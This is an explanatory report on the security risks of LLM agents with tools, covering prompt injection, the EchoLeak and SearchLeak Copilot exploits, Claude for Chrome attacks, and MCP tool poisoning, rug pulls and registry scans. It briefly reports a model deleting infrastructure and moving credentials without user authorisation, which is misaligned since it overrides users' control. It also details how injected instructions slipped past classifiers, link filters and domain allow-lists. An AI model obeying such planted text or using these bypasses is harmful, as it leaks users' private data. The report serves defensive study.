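# The security and regulatory risks of giving language-model agents access to tools

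## How an agent uses tools, and what giving it access means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Used alone as a chatbot, it can answer questions and draft letters, and a person decides what to do with the result. An LLM agent is the same kind of model run in a loop that lets it choose and call tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can trigger, such as sending an email, querying a database or making a payment. Agents appeal to businesses because an assistant that can look up an order and refund it saves more work than one that can only explain the refund policy.

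Connecting a model to tools also changes what can go wrong. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. The model may be identical in both cases, but the risk depends on which systems act on its output, and the organisation that deploys the agent chooses those systems.

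### One tool call, step by step

An office assistant might have three tools, which let it read an employee's mail, search the company's files, and send mail. The employee might ask the assistant to find the current price list and send it to a customer who requested it that morning.

Before the employee types anything, the operator (whoever builds and runs the agent's software) has to describe the tools to the model. In Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, each tool gets a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Operators can write their own tools or connect other people's, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The descriptions and the employee's request both go into the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step.

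The model then produces either ordinary prose or a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a tool. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains the tool's name, the inputs, and an identifier for matching the result to the request. Here the first request would be for the morning's mail. The request alone has no effect outside the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The operator's software extracts the inputs, performs the operation and adds the result to the context. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code behind the tool.

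With the customer's message now in the context, the model requests a file search, then requests to send an email with the price list attached, and finally tells the employee that the job is done. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practical guide for software teams, describes this process as one growing document to which the user, the model and the tools all add text. The customer's email is therefore in the same document as the employee's instructions.

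Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the operator's software receives anything. The operator can read afterwards what ran, but usually cannot stop an individual call.

### Where the authority sits

The software that carries out a tool call must present a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the request is authorised. A mail server, for example, requires one before it sends a message. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and data it permits. The model has no authority of its own; it produces text, and software that holds a credential acts on that text.

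Whoever issued the agent's credential decided what the agent can do, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose. If the file-search token opens the personnel folder, the agent can search that folder even if the operator has instructed the model in writing not to. Those instructions make a search less likely, but only a token scope that excludes the folder makes it impossible.

The mail server checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail. It cannot check whether the employee wanted this particular message sent, and the operator's software will not do so unless someone has built in that check. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, applies a classical security rule by treating the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output must be validated before anything executes it.

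### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software can also mistakenly run text as commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

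In one example, a recruitment system tells a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the agent's user or operator hides instructions in content the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or contact with the user, only a place to leave text that the agent will later read, such as an inbox, a web page or a support ticket.

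To help models distinguish the user's instructions from other text, developers label each part of the context by its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give no authority to commands in tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a passage. They found that how a passage sounds affects the assigned role more than its label does. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% where confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

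Training has nonetheless made these attacks much harder. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent a test assistant about 6,000 emails to extract a secret from it, and none succeeded. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Other results are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in content.

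A 3.77% success rate still matters because attackers can easily try again. If each attempt independently had that chance, twenty attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failures but still advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

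Prompt injection attacks can now look like routine office email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email about a restructuring, with a request to submit an employee's details to an outside address hidden among the action items. The attack worked half the time in testing. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context a person would have. OpenAI concludes that designers should assume some manipulation will succeed and limit what a manipulated agent can do.

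### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

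Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not keep them separate. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because its credentials come from the employee or the company, but anyone who knows the employee's email address can write some of the text that steers it.

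Hardy's solution was to attach authority to each request. The user gives the compiler a "capability", which both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler uses that capability for the user's output and a different one for its statistics. This works because the compiler's code fixes the purpose of each operation. An agent has to infer the purpose from its context, part of which the attacker has written. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says the risk can be reduced but not removed. Some designs, including CaMeL, use conventional software instead of the model to track which authority applies to each operation.

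He suggests that an organisation deciding what to connect should estimate the stakes by assuming the worst outcome of giving the attacker the tools directly. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule were applied strictly, the office assistant could do almost nothing after opening a stranger's email, which would be safe but would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

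The more general rule is least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, lists it among eight design principles. They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error", rather than as a defence against attackers. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse.

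This rule is hard to apply to agents because their tasks are open-ended. An engineer can list the files a payroll program needs because it does the same job every month, but the office assistant's task is whatever the employee types next. The operator can grant enough access for anything the employee might ask, which leaves most of it unused and open to abuse at any given moment. Alternatively, the operator can grant access task by task and accept the interruptions. *Agentic AI and Security* favours the second approach, with temporary access to live business data and read-only tokens wherever they are sufficient.

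### Removing one tool at a time

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a quick test for whether an attacker could use an injected instruction to steal data. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can make it fetch private data and send it out, which is called exfiltration. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had shown this since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

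The office assistant has the full trifecta. Suppose an outsider emails the employee a request to find the salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model reads the outsider's request along with everything else. If it follows the outsider's request, its credentials permit every resulting tool call.

Removing the tool that sends mail does not stop every leak. Willison points out that loading an image from the web, or showing the user a link to click, can also carry data to an outsider's server, so the operator has to close those routes too. Even with those routes closed, an injected instruction can distort what the employee reads, for example by putting a false bank account number into the summary of an invoice. And if the search token gives access to files the employee isn't permitted to see, the assistant may show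 the employee those files, with no outsider involved.

Removing file search instead puts the salary spreadsheet out of reach, but the two remaining tools still complete the trifecta, because a mailbox contains private data and receives untrusted content. Willison gives the example of a message asking an assistant to forward password-reset emails and then delete them, which would give the attacker access to the victim's other accounts. An attacker could also have the assistant write to colleagues in the employee's name.

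If the operator removes mail reading, outsiders lose their easiest way to give the assistant instructions. They may still be able to do so through files, because a company's shared folders hold CVs, supplier contracts and customers' attachments written by outsiders, any of which could contain an instruction. If every file really is internal, no outsider's text enters the context and the trifecta is incomplete. The assistant can still make mistakes, such as attaching the wrong price list or sending the right one to the wrong customer.

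Narrowing a tool's scope often keeps more of its value than removing it. The send tool could save drafts for the employee to approve, or send only to addresses inside the company, though the second option still leaves colleagues exposed to forged messages. Willison thinks that removing one of the three is the only reliable prevention, and that the agent's way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. The work can also be split between two sessions. The first reads the open web without access to anything private and writes notes. A person checks the notes, and a second session with access to the private material then uses them.

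The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do harm without sending data anywhere. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" widens the third element, external communication, to include changing state, such as deleting a record. Until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that reads only trusted text may therefore access sensitive systems and change them. This is a reasonable defence against injection, but it does not protect against the agent's own mistakes.

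### Three kinds of harm

Exposed data is information that reaches someone with no right to it. A chatbot without tools can reveal material from its training data, its operator's instructions, or what a user has typed. An agent can also reveal anything its credentials allow it to read, including documents nobody had considered when they switched it on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that the remedy depends on where the data is held, so stopping a model from memorising its training data does not fix a search tool whose scope is too wide.

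Someone abuses an agent's permissions by getting it to do what they could not do themselves. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will eventually meet a customer with a false story. Firms already set fixed limits on how much one worker can refund, however convincing the story. A chatbot with no refund tool can be misled into writing that the customer deserves a refund, but a person or another system must still issue it. Stealing data through the send tool is also an abuse of permissions, but data theft and other abuses need separate checks because an agent with no access to secrets may still be able to spend money or delete records.

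Damaging actions that no attacker caused are the hardest of the three to fit into ordinary security practice. In June 2026, NeuralTrust, a security vendor, summarised OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6. According to the summary, the Sol model took actions that users had not authorised more often than its predecessor did, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence. A filter for malicious text would not stop such actions, because there is no malicious text to block. A person may notice an error in a chatbot's advice before following it, but an agent with a valid credential can delete the wrong folder itself, and the file server will record a permitted request from an authorised account.

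## EchoLeak: one email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose an employee's private data by sending that employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before the researchers published their findings in June. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

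### How the email reached other documents

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software first searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the context. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Only people inside the organisation can question Copilot, but anyone can email a mailbox it searches.

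The instructions in the attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email among its results. Aim's researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many routine office subjects. The instructions were for the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and include it in a web address. A request to that address then sent the information to the attacker's server.

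Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the conversation so far and any files or messages it had retrieved.

As Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Copilot could not send emails on its own. The data leaked when Copilot's answer was displayed. The system therefore had all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out), even though Copilot had no tool for sending data.

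### The barriers that failed

Microsoft had a classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions and was supposed to keep them from the model. Many injections are conspicuous, for example when they address the assistant or tell it to ignore earlier instructions. Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Business email is full of requests, so a filter strict enough to stop this one would probably have stopped a lot of legitimate mail too.

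In case an injection got past the classifier, a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, so that the employee could not click one and send data to the attacker. However, the notation Copilot uses to format answers allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them.

Images were more dangerous than links because browsers load images automatically. Copilot's filter had the same gap for images as for links, so an image address containing private data could remain in the answer. The browser would request that address as soon as the answer appeared.

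As a further safeguard, the browser let Copilot's page load images only from a list of trusted domains. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would refuse to contact it even if the other filters failed. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, passing on the data.

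Copilot also normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email, but the attacker's email told the model not to mention that email. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

Each barrier was a sensible backup for the others, but Aim's researchers could study them one at a time. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

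### Why access control did not help

Copilot had permission to read everything it could leak. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains that Copilot gives each employee access only to their own data, but that this data can still be sensitive. If an employee is allowed to open a salary spreadsheet, a permission check will correctly let Copilot open it for them.

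Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The failure came after the permission check, when an outsider's text determined what Copilot did with the spreadsheet's contents. Ordinary access control limits which accounts may open a document, but it does not track the contents once they are in the model's context or establish whose instructions the model is following.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, replies that this is ordinary prompt injection and does not need its own term. Willison is right that the mechanism was familiar, but Ravia's definition suggests a useful check for whether text from outside the organisation is directing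 the use of data from inside it.

Tighter file permissions would have reduced the amount of data that could leak, but Copilot could still have leaked email from the employee's own mailbox.

### The fix, the severity score and the evidence of harm

Goldman reports that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss considered the response slow and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw and the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

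INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives it 7.5, based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no effect on the integrity or availability of data. These scores rate how damaging an attack could be and are not evidence that one took place.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers, and Aim knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists no exploitation. Outsiders cannot easily check Microsoft's statement, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and a victim might have noticed only a broken image. Still, researchers demonstrated the leak, and no theft is publicly known. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, which is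 accurate in the sense that the researchers' attack worked on a commercial product.

Aim's publications conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, says that the default configuration was at risk but that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it would have kept the attacker's email out of Copilot's context.

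### Testing the proposed remedies

Reddy and Gujral propose several remedies and include a table predicting which steps of the attack each would stop. Beside the table, they mention "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Another way to assess the remedies is to ask which part of the lethal trifecta each would remove.

| Proposed remedy | Part of the trifecta it targets | What could still go wrong |
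|---|---|---|
| Limit what the assistant can read | Private data | The mailbox alone may contain secrets |
| Filter incoming text | Untrusted content | An injection can resemble ordinary mail |
| Label outside text as having no authority | Untrusted content | The model may still follow it |
| Answer from internal sources by default | Untrusted content | Outside text returns when the user asks for it |
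| Check answers for links, images and secrets | A way out | The check may miss an unusual format or disguised data |
| Restrict web addresses and trusted domains | A way out | A trusted service may pass data on |
| Load images only from signed addresses | A way out | Ordinary links may remain |
| Ask the user before contacting outside sites | A way out | The user may approve without understanding |
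| Monitor outgoing data | A way out | An alert may come after the data has left |

Labelling outside text is the weakest of the proposals that sound strong, because the text stays in the same context as the private data and the defence depends on the model respecting the label. Experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will.

Keeping external email out of answers about internal matters is a much stronger defense. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", although they predict in their table that the same measure would not stop a zero-click leak. The trifecta supports the claim in their text, because an attacker's words cannot direct the use of private data if they never enter a context that contains it. The drawback is that Copilot could no longer draft a reply by combining a customer's email with the company's own files, which is one of the more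 useful things an office assistant can do. A user who asks for a summary of the inbox would also bring external email back into the context, next to private messages.

The table's predictions are more favorable for controls on outgoing connections, with strict lists of permitted addresses, signed image addresses and human approval each expected to stop the zero-click leak. Signed addresses are promising because an image would load only if trusted software had approved its exact address, and the model could not produce the signature. A list of trusted domains, which Microsoft already had, is harder to get right because whoever maintains it has to know whether any service on it will forward a request elsewhere.

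### SearchLeak: a similar way out a year later

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through the search feature in its enterprise version. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's real website, with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. One click opened Copilot, which treated the query as instructions and searched the victim's data.

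Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser treat any image code in Copilot's answer as plain text. But it took effect only when the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so the browser could request an image before the safeguard applied. The list of trusted domains should have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it included Bing, whose image-search service sent a request to the attacker's address from Microsoft's servers.

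Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the victim to click a link. The link itself contained the instructions, so excluding external email would not have stopped the attack. Checking the link's domain would not have helped much either, because the domain belonged to Microsoft. Copilot again worked with the victim's full permissions, so the attack could reach their emails, calendar entries and files. Varonis warns that stolen emails could include security codes for other accounts.

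Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. Varonis published its report on 15 June and says Microsoft has patched the flaw. The report describes a demonstration and cites no case of criminals using the method. Varonis advises companies to make output safe before the browser displays any of it, and to look for trusted domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. The second check would also have found the Teams service that EchoLeak used.

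### Claude for Chrome: a false click and a real account

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude read pages and act on them through accounts the user is already signed in to. Earlier in 2026, researchers at LayerX showed that another extension could send Claude its own instructions. Anthropic responded by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, but three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

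The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found a way to start these tasks with a fake click. Claude's extension did not check whether a click on the claude.ai website came from the user or from another extension's code. The attacker could only choose from instructions Anthropic had already written. Training a model to resist hidden instructions would not fix this, because the fake click triggered legitimate instructions.

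This attack was harder to set up than EchoLeak. The victim needed to have a malicious extension that could run code on claude.ai, and also had to approve the task unless they had turned on "Act without asking". Manifold demonstrated the false click but did not show that anyone had stolen a user's mail.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness under an earlier report from LayerX, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the extension's code and found the flaw still present in version 1.0.80, with no patch as of 14 July. In August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the release and described new defences against hidden instructions, but did not mention the false click.

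Those defences address an attack much closer to EchoLeak. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that, at a security conference in August, Zenity Labs used one email to take over Claude in Chrome when the user asked for an inbox summary. The hijacked assistant sent out the user's Gmail contents and shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, even in the mode that asks before acting. Zenity had told five browser-assistant vendors about its findings; some issued patches, and others said the behaviour was intended. In its August announcement, Anthropic says its newest safeguards stopped nearly all the injections in its own tests, but does not say whether they stop Zenity's attack.

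The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes a September demonstration by Forever Security in which a malicious extension could direct Claude in Chrome and three other browser agents. The researchers had not seen criminals using the technique. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could also run code on a user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude's desktop program. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features have the same design.

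Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that patches fix individual bugs but leave the agent with the same authority. Borah recommends keeping email, cloud administration and source code out of the browser profile that the agent uses. Borah works for a company that sells agent security, but the advice is easy to follow. The agent could still misuse any accounts that remain in that profile, but it would have no signed-in mailbox to read.

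## Connecting agents to other people's tools: the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft and Anthropic built the assistants in those cases and could patch them. Many agents also use tools that neither the operator nor the model's developer wrote. For example, a company that wants its office assistant to read a customer database can often use an MCP server that somebody else has already published. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Installing one can take minutes, and it brings a stranger's code and text into a system that holds the company's credentials.

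The protocol became popular because a tool's author can write one connector that works with many applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits. That figure includes repeat downloads, so it doesn't show how many organisations use the protocol.

### Whose authority a server has

The application the employee uses contains a client that connects to the server, requests a list of its tools and forwards the model's tool calls to it. The server may run on the employee's computer or on someone else's.

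A local server is a package that the application starts on the employee's own machine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that it runs under the employee's identity and inherits access to their files. A local server whose advertised tools only convert currencies could therefore open the employee's documents. The server also sits inside the company's network. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that local servers should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Those settings may include keys meant for other programs.

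A remote server runs on its publisher's machine or a rented one, and the client reaches it over the internet. It can't read the user's disk, but it receives whatever the model puts into a tool call, along with any token the user has granted it. Strangers can also use it unless it requires a credential. Its publisher can replace the code at any time, without the user downloading anything.

### Tool poisoning

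When a client connects, the server returns a list of its tools and their descriptions, and the client copies both into the model's context. The server's author has therefore written part of the context before any tool has run.

Tool poisoning means hiding malicious instructions in that list. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to send an email or wait for a search to retrieve the instructions. The currency converter's description could contain an instruction to read the employee's saved passwords first and include them in an extra input. A model that followed this instruction might read the passwords with a file tool from a different, legitimate server, then send them out in an ordinary-looking request to convert euros, which could still return the correct result.

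*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven client applications handled such descriptions. Five did not check them for suspicious text before passing them to the model. Some applications ask the user to approve each tool call, but in one demonstration the stolen credentials were in an input called "sidenote", which the user could see only by scrolling sideways in the approval window.

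Six of the seven clients used the same model but had different outcomes, so the choice of client software matters as well as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which poisoned descriptions succeeded up to 72.8% of the time. That highest rate was for o1-mini, a model from 2024, and is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Rug pulls and the supply chain

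In a rug pull, a server works as expected until people trust it and then becomes malicious. This can happen even if its author never planned it. Attackers have taken over honest maintainers' accounts in older software registries and published malicious releases under their names, and they could do the same to the maintainer of an MCP server.

This is a supply-chain risk because an organisation depends on software from people it doesn't supervise, who in turn depend on other people's software. Approving a server at installation covers only its tools as they were that day. A remote server can change between two tool calls, and a local one can change when the application next starts if the user's settings specify the latest version of the package instead of a fixed one.

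Long-established registries have developed defences such as signed packages and automated malware checks. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) finds that the MCP ecosystem largely lacks these, and tries to measure how much that matters.

### A census of the public registry

In August 2026, Kraishan collected every entry in the protocol's official public registry, which listed 21,643 servers. About four fifths linked to a usable repository on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, two thirds of the total. A scanner searched this code for 31 patterns covering eight kinds of weakness. It did not run the servers, so it could detect a line that switches off authentication but not whether that server was exposed to the internet.

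Scanners of this sort raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample by hand. It comprised 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 from each of the seven classes that had produced any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The scanner's precision, the share of its findings that were real, was 56% overall but varied widely between classes.

The most common serious weakness was unauthenticated network exposure. This covers code that accepts connections from any network, turns authentication off, or lets pages from any website call the server. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan judged 30 of the 42 sampled findings to be real, a precision of 0.71. Applying that precision to the flagged servers gives an estimate of roughly 980 servers, or about 6.8%.

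The estimate for command injection, in which text from a tool call reaches the operating system as a command, falls much more after correcting for false positives. The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, but only 7 of the 42 sampled findings were real. Multiplying 1.06% by 7/42 gives 0.18%, or about 25 servers, so the raw figure was six times the corrected estimate. Pattern matching can easily find code that runs commands, but it can't easily establish whether an outsider's text reaches that code.

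Across all the high-severity classes, the correction reduces the share of affected servers from 11.1% to about 7.6%. This estimate is rough because one person did all the labelling and 42 findings per class is a small sample. For network exposure, Kraishan's 95% interval is 5.4% to 7.9%.

The correction removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan found real weaknesses in 2 of the 120 apparently clean files and treats this 1.7% miss rate as small. But the rate is per file, and the average repository contributed about 19 files, so the share of servers with a missed weakness could be considerably higher.

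### What changes after approval

Of the registered servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next and found that the description, packages or remote address had changed at least once for 51.1% of these servers. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

Most of these silent changes are probably harmless. Rewriting a description counts as one even if the publisher only improved the wording, and 36.4% of the multi-version servers had changed theirs. The 40.6% is a share of servers with more than one version. Those same servers make up about 17% of the whole registry.

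The 370 servers that kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server of the change.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may reflect immature development practices, and does not claim that one causes the other. The correlation could still help a buyer, who can see a server's registry history without reading its code.

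Among the servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan measures this time from when the publisher lists the server, not from when a user installs it, and so goes too far in concluding that a user's review at installation would typically describe a server that had already changed. Some of the early changes may also be corrections to a new listing.

A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's number of findings and its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. After controlling for code size and age, the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. The scanner flagged 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers for a high-severity weakness,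 before any correction for false alarms.

Kraishan also reports a peak of 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth, and suggests that those servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. But differences in popularity can't explain this peak, because almost half of the scanned servers have no stars, so the lowest four tenths are tied at zero.

### Testing live servers

Padilla instead tested running servers in July 2026, gathering addresses from eleven sources, confirming 640 MCP servers on the public internet and fully auditing 414 of them. (The match with Kraishan's 414 labelled items is a coincidence.) Sending requests to a live server can reveal faults in its operator's setup that the published code may not show.

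Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities, confirmed by manual checking, and reported them to the maintainers. In one, a document-search tool passed the user's query straight to its database, which allowed SQL injection. In another, a tool for fetching web pages accepted any address, including that of an internal Amazon service that supplies cloud credentials. Padilla inferred that the tool could reach this service because a response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but did not retrieve any credentials.

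Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to use another service through a token, without handing over a password. The token can expire and can have a narrow scope. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. In the one round of scanning for which Padilla gives the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla refers at one point to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", which confuses lacking OAuth with requiring no credential.

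The sample also leans towards unprotected servers. Padilla left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, and those are the ones most likely to have a proper login. The study did not cover local servers. The 91.8% therefore applies to servers that a stranger could test, not to MCP servers in general.

Least privilege is harder to achieve without OAuth. A fixed key usually works until somebody replaces it, and it may give every user the same access. In the vulnerabilities Padilla reported, fixed tokens were often predictable or empty. But a server that only looks up public train times may not need a login. A server with flawless OAuth can still have a poisoned description, because OAuth controls who may call the server, not what the server's author wrote.

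Padilla's most alarming result is that 687 tools across the 640 servers appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. Padilla identified them mainly from their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands. Some may run in a sealed environment where commands can do little damage, but any that don't would let a stranger control the machine.

### Why counts of tool poisoning disagree

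Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. A year earlier, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), by Hasan and colleagues, analysed 1,899 open-source servers. According to Huang and colleagues, it found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or about 104. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414.

The detectors count different things, which is part of the explanation. Kraishan used four patterns for overt attacks, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide its actions from the user or read a credential file before doing anything else. A disguised instruction, written like the EchoLeak email to resemble ordinary business prose, would not match them. Padilla's category is much broader and includes servers whose list of tools changed between two checks without a notice, which could be a rug pull or a normal update.

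False alarms are also hard to avoid. A tool description is supposed to instruct the model, for example to look up a customer's number before issuing a refund, so a detector that looks for commands addressed to the model will also flag many harmless ones. Kraishan suggests that differences between published MCP figures may come as much from the detectors as from the servers. If a poisoning detector were right only as often as Kraishan's command-injection patterns, a reported poisoning rate of 5.5% would fall to about 0.9%. This is only an illustration, since a different detector could be much more or less precise.

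The server populations also differ. Hasan and colleagues collected their servers from other sources before September 2025, the date of the earliest records in the official registry.

Kraishan's finding of no overt poisoning is also weaker than it looks. The scanner could search for poisoning patterns only in the tool descriptions it extracted, which came from 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Kraishan calculates that the true rate of overt poisoning is at most 0.027%, but this assumes that the scanner read the descriptions for all 14,353 servers. The evidence suggests that overt poisoning is rare in the official registry, but neither it nor the 5.5% figure measures how common disguised poisoning is.

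### Harmless tools in combination

A server can also be dangerous when each of its tools looks acceptable. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. The first runs commands but blocks any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. The second writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to save the forbidden command in a script, then use the first to run it. The first tool checks only the request, which doesn't contain the forbidden word.

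Ordinary code analysis misses this because neither tool calls the other. The model or the user decides the order of the calls while the agent is working. Zha and colleagues built a scanner for such chains and ran it on 10,121 servers. It produced 27,123 findings, 8,422 of which involved more than one tool.

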